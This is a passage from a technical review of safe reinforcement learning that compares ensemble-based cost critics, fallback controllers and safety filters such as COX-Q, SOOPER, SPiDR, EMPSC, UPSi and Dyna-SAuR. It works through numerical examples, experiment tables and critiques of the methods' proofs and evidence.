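McCarthy and colleagues varied the number of cost critics on PointButton1, where the robot must press the right button among static and moving obstacles. In separate tests, they limited the CVaR of the cost to 10 over the worst half and over the worst quarter of episodes. Each cost below is the CVaR over the same fraction of episodes as the limit.

| Critics | ORAC reward, worst half | ORAC CVaR | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC reward, worst quarter | ORAC CVaR | WCSAC CVaR |
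|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 | 12.0 |

Adding critics did not consistently improve results. When the limit applied to the worst half, ORAC met it with two or five critics but exceeded it with three or eight, and two critics gave the highest reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter, ORAC met it only with eight critics, which also gave the highest reward. WCSAC met the limit in one of its eight settings, with three critics and the worst quarter, where its reward fell to 6.6.

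Much of this pattern could be noise. McCarthy and colleagues ran only four seeds per algorithm for this ablation, and ORAC's CVaR with eight critics varied by 5.2 around its average of 14.1 in the worst-half setting. Adding critics also need not improve results steadily, because small ensembles tend to understate the spread. For independent normal estimates, the measured standard deviation averages 0.56 of the true one with two critics and 0.90 with eight. CAL adds this spread to the cost, so a larger ensemble makes it more cautious, while ORAC subtracts it, so a larger ensemble makes its exploration bolder unless the designer also lowers β_C.

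The choice of multipliers also affected whether ORAC met the limit. With five critics and the worst-half limit, ORAC met it on PointButton1 at β_C = 1, with a CVaR of 9.6, but not at 0.5 (14.3) or 1.5 (10.3). It also exceeded the limit when the reward multiplier was changed from 4 to 2 or 5. The main results use the setting that performed best on the same task, so they may overstate how well ORAC would do on a new one.

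Changing how CVaR was computed had a larger effect than most changes in ensemble size. In a five-seed test on PointButton1, WCSAC's original quantile network produced a CVaR of 25.8 for the worst half. Rewriting CVaR as an ordinary expectation, which is easier to optimise, reduced this to 13.0.

### COX-Q limits the cost of exploring

COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) keeps ORAC's optimistic bounds but limits how far they can move an action. It trains five cost critics with 25 or 32 quantiles each. During training, it pools and sorts the quantiles from all critics and can discard the lowest ones to counter underestimation of cost. If the pooled estimates are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, dropping the lowest raises the average from 6 to 7. For exploration, it uses the standard deviation across critics at each quantile as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

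When the estimated cost is within the budget, the exploration rule moves the action in the direction that increases the optimistic reward estimate. When the estimated cost exceeds the budget, the rule combines the directions for higher reward and lower cost and removes any part that would lower reward or raise cost.

For example, suppose an action consists of speed and steering, with equal exploration noise in both. The reward estimate rises fastest in the direction (4, 1), and the cost estimate in the direction (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is (4, 1) − 0.5 × (2, −1) = (3, 1.5). This still raises the cost estimate, at a rate of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1.5 = 4.5. Removing the part that points along the cost direction leaves (1.2, 2.4), which increases speed less and steering more. In this direction, the reward estimate rises while the cost estimate stays level.

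COX-Q then limits the length of the move to keep the estimated cost within the budget. If the average cost estimate is 8, the budget is 10 and each unit of movement adds 4, the action can move by at most 0.5. If the estimate is 12 and the move would raise it, the length is zero, although the policy's ordinary random noise remains. This limit relies on accurate critics, so the algorithm also compares the budget with the costs the agent has recently incurred. When those costs are too high, it reduces the maximum length of later moves, even if the critics' estimates are low.

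On four tasks in which simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection close to the budget, especially in the middle and late phases of training. In an ablation, most of the gain in reward came from the quantile critics. Adding ORAC's exploration to them raised the training cost, and COX-Q's limits brought it back under control.

The limits made little difference in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. Obstacles were sparse, and the directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. The critics also underestimated the cost early in training, so a rule based on their estimates allowed violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* concludes that underestimation, not the exploration rule, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

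The driving tests used the SMARTS simulator, in which the car has to overtake, cross an intersection or turn at a T-junction among other vehicles. The ORAC variant in this comparison had the same quantile critics as COX-Q, so the two differed mainly in how they explored. The unsafe events in training were collisions and driving off the road.

| Scenario | Method | Collisions in 2,000 test episodes | Timeouts in testing | Unsafe events in training |
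|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC variant | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| | ORAC variant | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC variant | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL in every scenario and at most about half as many training accidents as the ORAC variant. In overtaking, the ORAC variant collided about as rarely as COX-Q but failed to reach the goal in time in 44% of episodes. CAL, which does not explore optimistically, had the fewest training accidents in all three scenarios. Each algorithm was trained only once because training took so long. The 2,000 test episodes therefore measure one policy precisely but don't show how another training run would turn out.

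Pooling the quantiles also gives all critics similar training signals, which may make them too alike in unfamiliar situations. The COX-Q paper names this as the method's main limitation and suggests randomised prior functions as a remedy. Shared targets had a similar effect in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, where ensemble members agreed without having learned more.

### A maximum over four critics

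An ensemble of cost critics can also check individual actions after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a policy whose weights no longer change. The policy adapts to a new task by taking the record of its earlier steps and episodes as an input. At each step, their shield compares the remaining budget B with the highest of four critics' estimates, Q⁺(a), for each candidate action a. It gives the action the weight

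exp(−max(0, Q⁺(a) − B)).

Suppose 5 units of budget remain and the policy has sampled two actions, whose highest cost estimates are 4 and 7. Their weights are 1 and 0.135, so the shield picks the second with a probability of 12%. It discourages an action that looks too costly but does not forbid it. In the experiments, the shield also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison. With a factor of 1.25 and no other rescaling, the second action's probability rises to 32%. The larger budget offsets some of the caution added by using the highest estimate.

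Kwon and colleagues call the maximum a "deployment-time heuristic". Their theorem limits how much the margin, which is the remaining budget minus the estimated future cost, can shrink in one step. The limit is the critic's inconsistency between successive estimates plus an allowance for the error in a learned prediction of the next state. These losses add up over an episode. At 0.05 per step, they could total 10 units of cost over 200 steps. The theorem does not guarantee that the shielded policy stays within its budget, because the shield can still select actions with a negative margin.

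A consistent upper estimate for the present action should be at least the cost of this step plus the lowest estimate among the next candidate actions. Kwon and colleagues measured how often the critics met a discounted version of this condition, with the maximum and with the average:

| Environment | Steps that pass with the average | Steps that pass with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% |
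| Point navigation | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car navigation | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

The maximum made the estimates less consistent in two of the five environments because it raises both sides of the comparison. Suppose two critics both estimate 5 for the current action, and estimate 4 and 6 for the only possible next action. If the current step has zero cost, the averages are consistent because both are 5. The maxima are 5 and 6, so the current estimate is too low.

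The shielded policy still did well in most of the main tests. On the four-legged Ant, its return was 31% higher than the unshielded policy's and its cost 74% lower. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its cost was 81% lower, but its return was also 39% lower. On Point and Car, it had higher costs than the unshielded policy in the first one or two episodes, before the shield had much experience of the new task. Shielding also involved extra training objectives, so these comparisons do not isolate the benefit of taking the maximum.

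### When caution hides the safer action

A cautious cost estimate can be high enough to protect the budget but still be useless for learning. To make a policy safer, the algorithm must identify which available actions have lower costs. Suppose four of five critics estimate costs of 5, 15 and 29 for passing a pillar slowly, at medium speed and fast. The fifth is poorly trained and estimates 30 for all three.

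| Estimate | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 18 | 29.2 |
| Average + 0.5 standard deviations | 15 | 21 | 29.4 |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Largest of the five | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With k = 0.5, the slow pass still looks clearly safer than the fast one, although the difference has shrunk from 19.2 to 14.4. With k = 2 or the maximum, the estimates are flat, so the policy update has no information about how to reduce the cost. With a budget of 25, the multiplier keeps rising anyway.

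Experiments with these algorithms show signs of the problem. CAL earned less reward when k was too high. WCSAC sometimes took neither path in GuardedMaze, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimates of the long path's cost. In the COX-Q experiments, CAL ran with one update per step instead of 20, because frequent updates quickly made it too conservative when each step's cost was either 0 or 1. COX-Q discarded no quantiles in the navigation tasks, where discarding too many could suppress learning.

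MICE, which Gao and colleagues proposed to counter underestimation, uses a memory of unsafe states rather than disagreement between critics to determine where to be cautious. It adds an artificial cost around those states, so the critic overestimates the risk there. If the car has hit a pillar, the critic's estimates rise near that pillar, while the differences between actions on the open floor remain intact. MICE was built for on-policy learning, but *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* suggests the idea could also work with a replay buffer.

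A memory of this kind can only contain dangers that the agent has already met, so MICE has no record of a new type of obstacle until the first collision, whereas the cost estimates in an ensemble may at least differ before then. After the collision, the memory is more dependable because it still records the danger even if all the critics' estimates later become too low.

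## SOOPER and EMPSC: handing over to a safe controller

A designer can let a trusted controller take over when the learned policy becomes too risky, instead of making the learned policy itself cautious. This fallback policy may be slow and earn little reward, as long as it is safe. For the car, it might brake and steer widely around every pillar. The learned policy acts only while the fallback could still take over without breaking the constraint. To check this, the agent only needs to predict the cost of taking one more action and then following the fallback, not the cost of following its new policy for a whole episode.

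*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a budget on expected cost. Its algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data and uses it as the fallback.

### The hand-over rule

Let c_<t be the discounted cost that the car has incurred in the episode before step t. When the learned policy proposes an action a_t, a critic estimates Q(s_t, a_t), the discounted cost of taking this action once and following the fallback from then on. The learned policy keeps control if

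c_<t + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d.

Otherwise the fallback takes over. To train the critic, SOOPER simulates the fallback with the average prediction of an ensemble of dynamics models and charges

c(s, a) + λ‖σ_n(s, a)‖

at every step. As in ActSafe, σ_n is the members' disagreement about the next state and λ is a fixed number that sets the degree of caution. The penalty is essential because the simulation follows the average model, which in the earlier corridor example drives straight between two walls that the individual members predict the car will hit.

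ActSafe sums this penalty along the whole route of the new policy. In SOOPER, all but the first simulated step follow the fallback, so the penalty depends mostly on how well the agent knows the fallback's route. The car can therefore enter unfamiliar ground as long as the fallback's route out is familiar. Vignola and colleagues still consider penalties of this kind too conservative.

Suppose the cost budget is 25 over 1,000 steps, or 2.5 when discounted with γ = 0.99. After 50 steps, the car has accumulated a discounted cost of 1.2. At step 51, the learned policy's action would steer the car between two pillars, where the ensemble members disagree more.

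| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 + 0.605 × 1.9 = 2.35 | Learned policy acts |
| 51 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 + 0.599 × 2.4 = 2.64 | Fallback takes over |

Without the penalty, the total at step 51 would be 2.16 and the car would drive into the gap. The check at step 50 had already allowed for a hand-over at step 51, with an estimated total of 2.35.

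Discounting weakens the rule late in a long episode. At step 500, γ^t is 0.0066, so even a collision at every remaining step would add at most 0.66 to the total. If the car has more than that left in its budget, predicted collisions alone can't trigger a hand-over.

### The induction and a gap in it

Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They argue by induction over the steps of an episode. At the start, the fallback meets the budget under every model that the agent's prior knowledge allows, so handing over immediately is safe. If the learned policy acts at step t − 1, the check on that action has already bounded the cost of handing over at step t. At step t, either the next action passes the check, or the fallback takes over and the cost stays within that bound. In the proof, once the fallback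 takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends.

To make the estimate an upper bound on the true cost, the theorem sets λ with nearly the same formula as ActSafe's proof, but with γ/(1 − γ) in place of the episode length. With the values from the ActSafe example and γ = 0.99, λ is about 160,000, so a useful λ again has to be far smaller than the theorem's value.

The induction also has a gap. The bound from the previous step averages over that step's possible outcomes, but the fallback takes over only after the worse ones. For example, suppose the model is perfect, the budget is 2.5 and there is no discounting. An action leads with equal probability to a good position, from which the fallback would finish the episode with a total cost of 1.0, or to a bad one, from which it would finish with 3.8. The average is 2.4, so the action passes the check. After the bad outcome, the fallback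 takes over and the total is 3.8. After the good outcome, the learned policy stays in control and may bring the total to 2.4. The expected cost is then 3.1, which exceeds the budget.

The expected cost can exceed the budget by at most the average amount by which chance raises the estimate in the last step before a hand-over. For a car that repeats the check 60 times per second, this amount should usually be small, and the uncertainty penalty adds some margin. But the rule keeps the expected cost close to the budget only if a single step rarely changes the predicted cost by much.

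### Learning to avoid hand-overs

SOOPER trains the learned policy in simulation without a cost constraint. Whenever the rule would trigger a hand-over, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 40, the agent learns to take a safe detour that would earn 60, but to let the fallback take over when every alternative would earn less than 40. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this training problem because it needs no Lagrange multiplier.

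The agent also receives a reward bonus proportional to the ensemble's disagreement, which draws it towards unfamiliar states. New data from these states reduce the penalty in the hand-over rule, so the learned policy can keep control for longer. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER therefore needs no separate exploration phase.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best safe policy, summed over all N training episodes. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ stayed constant, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would multiply the bound on total regret by 10 and divide the bound on average regret per episode by 10. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so it allows very low rewards during exploration.

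In an ablation on a cart-pole and a simulated race car, costs fell and hand-overs became rarer during training when the simulation ended at each hand-over. Without these endings, costs stayed high because the policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The main simulated comparison covered five tasks from the Real-World RL suite, Safety Gym and a race-car simulator. The competing methods included SAILR, which, like SOOPER, hands over to a backup policy, and two standard constrained algorithms that are not designed to stay safe while learning. Wendl and colleagues trained each starting policy under altered dynamics, then continued training under the true dynamics, with five random seeds. SOOPER was the only method whose highest recorded cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any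 other method that met the constraint.

Two further simulated tests changed the source of the starting policy. In one, the policy came from 2 million recorded steps of Safety Gym's easier Goal task. In the other, a cart-pole agent received three greyscale images at a time, and SOOPER learned its dynamics model from the output of a pretrained image encoder. In both tests, the agent met its constraint and clearly improved on the starting policy.

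In a hardware test, SOOPER trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a target behind three tyres, much as in SBSRL's test. The starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout training. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test would give, because nobody had designed the differences between the simulator and the real car. As in SBSRL's test, however, a single bad run might not show in the published averages.

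A good fallback also speeds up learning. One experiment halved the goal size in Safety Gym from 0.3 to 0.15, which made the goal harder to find. Agents that learned their policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the policy for the larger goal and used a hand-written braking rule as its fallback stayed safe but learned slowly. SOOPER used the larger-goal policy as both its starting point and its fallback, and learned fastest.

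SOOPER also stayed within its budget when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. These disturbances violate the theorem's assumption that normal noise is added to the next state, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its theory.

### SPiDR: the penalty without a fallback

A robot whose policy is fixed after training can use an uncertainty penalty without a hand-over rule. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy entirely in simulation. It builds on domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction or motor strength between simulators so that the policy learns to cope with all of them. Domain randomisation normally imposes a mean constraint, which limits the average cost over the simulators.

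The true cost can be higher than this average. As and colleagues prove that the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Nobody can measure this distance before the robot has run, so SPiDR replaces it with disagreement among n simulators. At each step, every simulator predicts the next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm adds

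λ Σ_j Var(s_1j, …, s_nj)

to the cost, where s_ij is coordinate j of simulator i's prediction. SOOPER's penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, whereas this one is proportional to the variance. If the predictions move twice as far apart, SPiDR's penalty becomes four times as large.

The theorem guarantees that the policy meets its budget on the real robot if the penalty is large enough for the true gap. Where all simulators make the same wrong prediction, the variance is zero and no choice of λ helps, so the proof requires real dynamics close to the simulated ones.

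As and colleagues tested five policies per machine on a race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR met the constraint on both. Plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but violated it badly in reality, and on the car it also earned less reward than SPiDR because it drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed all trials without falling, while RAMU, a robust algorithm run with its default settings, followed its commands in only about 12% of trials.

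In simulated tests on six tasks, SPiDR met every constraint, while domain randomisation met none. In one task, the training simulator left out some of the physics of the test environment, and only SPiDR stayed within the budget. Disagreement was therefore useful in at least one case where no training simulator was fully correct.

The team varied the number of simulators, n, from 1 to 128 on three walking and running tasks. The policy stayed within its budget on all three whenever n was at least 8, and larger values hardly affected the reward. Using up to 32 simulators slowed training only slightly, since a graphics card runs them in parallel and, unlike the members of a neural ensemble, they need no training themselves.

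SPiDR has no protection after deployment if the penalty was too small, because the policy doesn't monitor its costs and no other controller can take over. SOOPER can respond during the episode and learn from it, but it needs a safe starting policy. The two methods can work together, since Wendl and colleagues list SPiDR among the ways to train a cautious starting policy.

### EMPSC: a planner that corrects every action

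SOOPER either accepts the learned policy's action or hands over completely. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes EMPSC, which changes the action only as much as safety requires. EMPSC also uses fixed limits that the state must never exceed, such as a maximum tilt for a drone, rather than SOOPER's budget for expected cost.

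At every step, the learned policy proposes an action u, and a planner looks for a sequence of N actions v_0 to v_(N−1) that

minimises ‖u − v_0‖²

under three conditions that must hold in each model of the ensemble:

- the predicted states stay within the limits at all N steps;
- the actions stay within their own limits;
- the last predicted state lies in a terminal set, from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe.

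The system executes v_0 and then plans again. If u is already safe, v_0 equals u. If the planner finds no solution, the system follows the rest of the previous plan, which leads back to the terminal set. After N failures in a row, the algorithm allows plans that break the limits but penalizes them heavily.

Each model predicts a tube, a region around the planned path that should contain the true state. In one dimension, the tube's half-width w grows according to

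w_(k+1) = |F| w_k + s,

where s is the model's predicted standard deviation for one step and F is the share of a deviation that remains after the controller has corrected for it. If s is 1 centimetre and nothing corrects the car's path (F = 1), the tube reaches 5 centimetres to each side after five steps. If steering removes a fifth of the deviation at each step (F = 0.8), it reaches 3.4 centimetres. The plan must keep the entire tube within the limits. A half-width of one standard deviation is a small margin for the first step, as normal noise would leave it about a third of the time.

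Gronauer and colleagues argue that the system stays safe if the true state always falls inside at least one model's tube or between the tubes. The space between the tubes is safe because the permitted region must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For the same reason, EMPSC's limits can't describe a pillar in the middle of a hall, since safe paths can pass on either side of it.

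### EMPSC's violations and the effect of more models

The experiments used ensembles of five on four simulated tasks with 2 to 12 state dimensions: a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone. Before training, a simple controller collected 8,000 steps of safe data per task, which would take less than three minutes on a real machine running at 50 steps per second. An episode ended at the first violation, so the violation count equals the number of failed episodes.

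EMPSC had significantly fewer violations than the five other algorithms in the comparison, including CPO and a multiplier method, though one of them came close on the drone. The multiplier method earned slightly more reward than EMPSC. When Gronauer and colleagues added a rough physical model whose parameters were 20% off, the number of violations fell by roughly another factor of ten. With this model, EMPSC had no violations on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. Adding an approximate physical model to a learned ensemble therefore seems very valuable, presumably because the physical model still gives sensible predictions where there are no data.

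The planner failed to find a solution in 0% to 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to 39% on the two-jointed arm, where the system often had to rely on old plans or softened limits.

Gronauer and colleagues tested ensembles of 1, 3 and 5 models on the pendulum. They averaged over 54 combinations of settings with five trials each, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of the other settings. Larger ensembles had fewer violations, but they also made the agent more cautious, because any one model can reject an action. Suppose the car approaches a wall and the learned policy proposes 3 metres per second. Four models allow at most 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9, so the planner reduces the speed to 2.6. If a fifth model allows only 1.1, the planner reduces it to 1.1. If that limit is low only because the fifth model trained badly, the car loses reward without becoming safer.

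Planning also takes longer with more models. On the pendulum, each step took 89 milliseconds with one model, 872 with five and 1,943 with ten. A controller that runs at 50 steps per second has only 20 milliseconds for each step. The measurements used a single processor core and started every search from scratch, so a better implementation could be much faster. Still, the team could use only very small networks, with at most 20 units in each hidden layer, and left real robots and Safety Gym's larger tasks for future work.

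### UPSi: stay where the models are accurate

EMPSC's ensemble members may all make the same wrong prediction, and the planner's search tends to find such errors, as policy optimisation does. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, criticise EMPSC's tubes as heuristic for this reason. Their method, UPSi, also plans ahead and changes the proposed action as little as possible, but it treats noise and disagreement separately.

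UPSi combines the members into a single prediction, giving more weight to those that predict less noise. It widens the tube only for noise and for the error of approximating curved dynamics by straight lines. Disagreement doesn't widen the tube at all. It determines instead where the planner may go. For each state and action, UPSi calculates the share of the total variance that comes from noise:

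G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the members' means).

The average of G over the state dimensions must stay above a threshold along the entire plan. With a threshold of 0.7, the plan may pass through a point where the noise variance is 4 and the disagreement variance is 1, because G is 0.8 there. If the disagreement variance were 12, G would be 0.25 and the plan could not pass through that point, even if every ensemble member predicted that it was safe.

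Because G is a ratio, it permits more disagreement in noisy systems. A noise variance of 400 and a disagreement variance of 100 also give 0.8, although the models' predictions are ten times as far apart as in the first case. The tube then widens because of the noise, but not because of the models' errors.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded and that the dynamics are smooth with known constants. It also assumes that, inside the permitted region, the ensemble's combined prediction is unbiased and no member underestimates the noise. In a cart-pole test with known constants, 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted tubes.

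The learning experiments used a simpler version of UPSi without the allowance for approximation error, so the formal guarantee does not apply to them. On the pendulum, cart-pole and drone tasks from the EMPSC paper, with eight seeds, UPSi reduced violations compared with EMPSC and earned about as much reward as MBPO without a safety filter. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest this is because planners exploit model errors more easily in higher dimensions. The comparison supports restricting plans to well-modelled regions, although UPSi also differs from EMPSC in the shape of its tubes. UPSi's planner is still too slow for real-time control.

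### Dyna-SAuR: leaving the known region counts as a failure

A planner has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training a second policy as the safety filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains the filter entirely inside a learned ensemble model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the system is safe and the model's uncertainty stays below a threshold. Failing and entering a region where the model is too uncertain both end the simulation with the same reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for γ = 0.99.

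The value that the filter learns has a direct interpretation. If Q is the expected discounted sum of these rewards, the expected time until the system leaves the safe and well-modelled region is at least

log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ)) / 2)

steps. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps and a value of 90 means at least 298. The estimate applies inside the model, so it carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate where its uncertainty is low.

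The filter draws a boundary through the space of possible actions, and the system executes the permitted action closest to the one the control policy proposed. For a car with speed and steering commands between −1 and 1, the boundary might permit only speeds up to 0.5. A proposed action of (0.9, 0.2) would then become (0.5, 0.2). A small extra penalty in training discourages boundaries that are stricter than necessary.

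Once the filter passes a test in the model, the control policy collects real data under the filter's supervision. The algorithm retrains the model on the new data, which enlarges the well-modelled region, and then trains a new filter and control policy from scratch.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal close to its limits and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of the three comparison methods, and at most one failure per seed on the cart-pole. It earned the highest reward of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about as much as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on Walker. One comparison method, which used a similar learned model without a safety filter, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

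PPO with a multiplier failed more often partly because it has no model to predict falls. The model-based method without a filter is a better comparison because it received the same initial data, and it also failed at least 100 times as often. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's reward stopped improving, and its well-modelled region grew less than on the cart-pole. Eisele and colleagues name exploration in high dimensions as a limitation.

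### What has to be in place before training

All five methods reduce risk during learning or deployment by relying on something that existed beforehand:

| Method | Initial controller | Initial data or simulators | What the uncertainty estimate must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A fallback that meets the budget in every plausible model | The simulator or recordings used to train the fallback | The true dynamics lie within a known multiple of the disagreement |
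| SPiDR | None | Simulators with varied physics | The penalty is at least as large as the gap to reality requires |
| EMPSC | A controller that keeps the system safe in a small region | Recordings of that controller | The true state lies within or between the members' tubes |
| UPSi | A controller of the same kind | Recordings of that controller | Where disagreement is low, the model is unbiased and doesn't underestimate noise |
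| Dyna-SAuR | None | Recordings from any source and a definition of failure | Where uncertainty is low, the model is accurate |

A safe controller is easy to find for some machines and hard for others. In EMPSC's pendulum task, even random actions were safe because the motor was too weak to swing the pendulum to its limit without deliberately building up the swing. A car on an empty floor can brake, but a drone in the air can't switch off its motors. The controller also has to keep the machine safe after taking over, when the machine may be moving faster or be closer to an obstacle than it would ever be under that controller alone. SOOPER's critic estimates the cost of these late hand-overs, but recordings of a cautious controller contain few examples of them.

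The cart-pole shows why the initial data matter. Its controller balances the pole near upright, so the initial data cover only a narrow range of angles. Gronauer and colleagues report that the system soon reaches angles outside this range, where the controller can't yet stabilise it, and that the problem of collecting enough data around such unstable states is still unsolved.

All of these methods also fail if the members share an error, as in the wet floor example. Suppose the wet floor raises the true value at step 50 to 4, while the penalised estimate is still 1.9. The episode's total would then be 1.2 + 0.605 × 4 = 3.6, well above the budget of 2.5, yet the rule lets the learned policy continue. When the fallback eventually takes over, it slides on the same floor. Filters that work on compressed camera images can fail in the same way if the encoder drops the sign of danger, as in the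 glass wall example.

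## Tests in which disagreement gave a poor warning

The wet floor and the glass wall are invented examples, but several recent experiments with simulated robots and cars found comparable failures. In some, the ensemble members agreed on a wrong prediction. In others, their disagreement may have been a fair measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the designers used it as a measure of danger.

### A robot among moving obstacles

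Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot received distance readings from 32 laser beams, the goal's relative position and its own speed, but not the obstacles' speeds. An episode ended when the robot hit something, reached the goal or had taken 200 steps.

Wang trained four types of dynamics model on the same 200 episodes and combined each with the same planner. At every step, the planner drew 50 random sequences of ten actions, predicted where each would take the robot, and carried out the first action of the sequence that ended closest to the goal. Wang then tested each model with the planner on 200 episodes.

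| Model | How it predicts | Squared error ten steps ahead | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | A physical formula plus a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Purely learned | A network without the formula | 1.47 | 14% |
| Recurrent world model | A compressed state, as in LAMBDA and ActSafe | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble | The average of three residual models | 0.90 | 38% |

The ensemble predicted more accurately than a single residual model, but the robot collided more than twice as often when it planned with the ensemble. The planner used only the members' average prediction, so the 38% measures how well the robot planned with an averaged model, not how well disagreement works as a warning. Wang concludes that better predictions need not lead to better plans. It is unclear why averaging did so much harm. One possible cause is that the average of several predictions can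 be a path that no member predicts, as in the corridor example.

### Uncertainty in place of a cost estimate

In a separate experiment, Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and added a risk term, so that the planner minimised the distance to the goal plus λ times the risk. The first version of this term used the model's uncertainty along the planned path, which for an ensemble is the members' disagreement. The second used laser readings to calculate the path's shortest distance to an obstacle, and the third used them to calculate the time until the path came within 0.4 metres of one. The fourth used a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict whether a collision would follow.

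| Risk term | Collisions at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty seems to have raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of 200 episodes are independent, this difference is 1.75 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about 8% of such comparisons. A paired test would be more suitable because Wang used the same layouts for every risk term, but the published paired test compares uncertainty only with the collision predictor. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

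Wang also compared disagreement with the distance to the nearest obstacle at about 50,000 visited states. The correlation between disagreement and closeness was 0.108, so disagreement accounted for only about 1% of the variation in closeness. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang's explanation is that a moving obstacle becomes easy to predict once the lasers detect it, so the ensemble members agree about it. They disagree more in open areas with little data. The penalty pushed the robot from those areas into predictable places, including narrow passages between obstacles.

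A measure of epistemic uncertainty can be sound even if it correlates weakly with danger. If the car has hit a pillar a hundred times, its models should agree that the next attempt will also end in a collision. The algorithms in earlier sections therefore add disagreement to a predicted cost, whereas Wang's planner penalized disagreement without a predicted cost. Suppose a familiar route past a pillar has a predicted cost of 8 and a disagreement of 0.2, and an unfamiliar route across open floor has a predicted cost of 0 and a disagreement of 1. With λ = 5, a penalty on disagreement alone is 1 for the pillar route and 5 for the open floor, so the planner chooses the pillar route. Adding the predicted costs gives 9 and 5, so it chooses the open floor. Wang's experiment is good evidence against using uncertainty instead of a cost estimate, but it does not test a confidence-bound constraint.

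Other details limit the weight of this study, a workshop paper based on simulations. Most of its evidence comes from one environment, and an ensemble of three members gives only a rough estimate of spread. Wang restricts the claim to robots that observe only part of their situation and face sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe positions. The 26% collision rate without a penalty matches none of the four models in the first experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly consistent. The paper reports about 57,000 training transitions, although 200 episodes of at most 200 steps can contain only 40,000. It also lists only the robot's own state and action as the collision predictor's inputs. The predictor's reported accuracy is hard to explain without the positions of the obstacles, which change in every episode.

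### Errors that grow while disagreement fades

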